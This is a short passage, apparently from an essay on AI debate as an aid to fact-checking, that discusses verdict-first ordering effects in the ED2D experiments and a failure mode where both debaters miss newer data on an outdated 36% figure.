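A debate has an advantage over a single explanation in the third row, because one side has to argue against the verdict. ED2D's results suggest that including this argument isn't enough when readers see the verdict first. A designer could show readers the arguments and evidence, ask for their own answer, and then show the verdict. None of these experiments tested that order or varied the details in the table one at a time.

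The last error is the hardest to notice. If neither side found the newer report, both may accept the 36% figure and argue only about what counts as urban. The transcript would look thorough, and every link would lead to a real page that supports the quotation. In such cases the fact-checkers ask an official or an academic for the missing information. To prompt a reader to do the same, the system would have to state that it had found no figure more recent than 2008.
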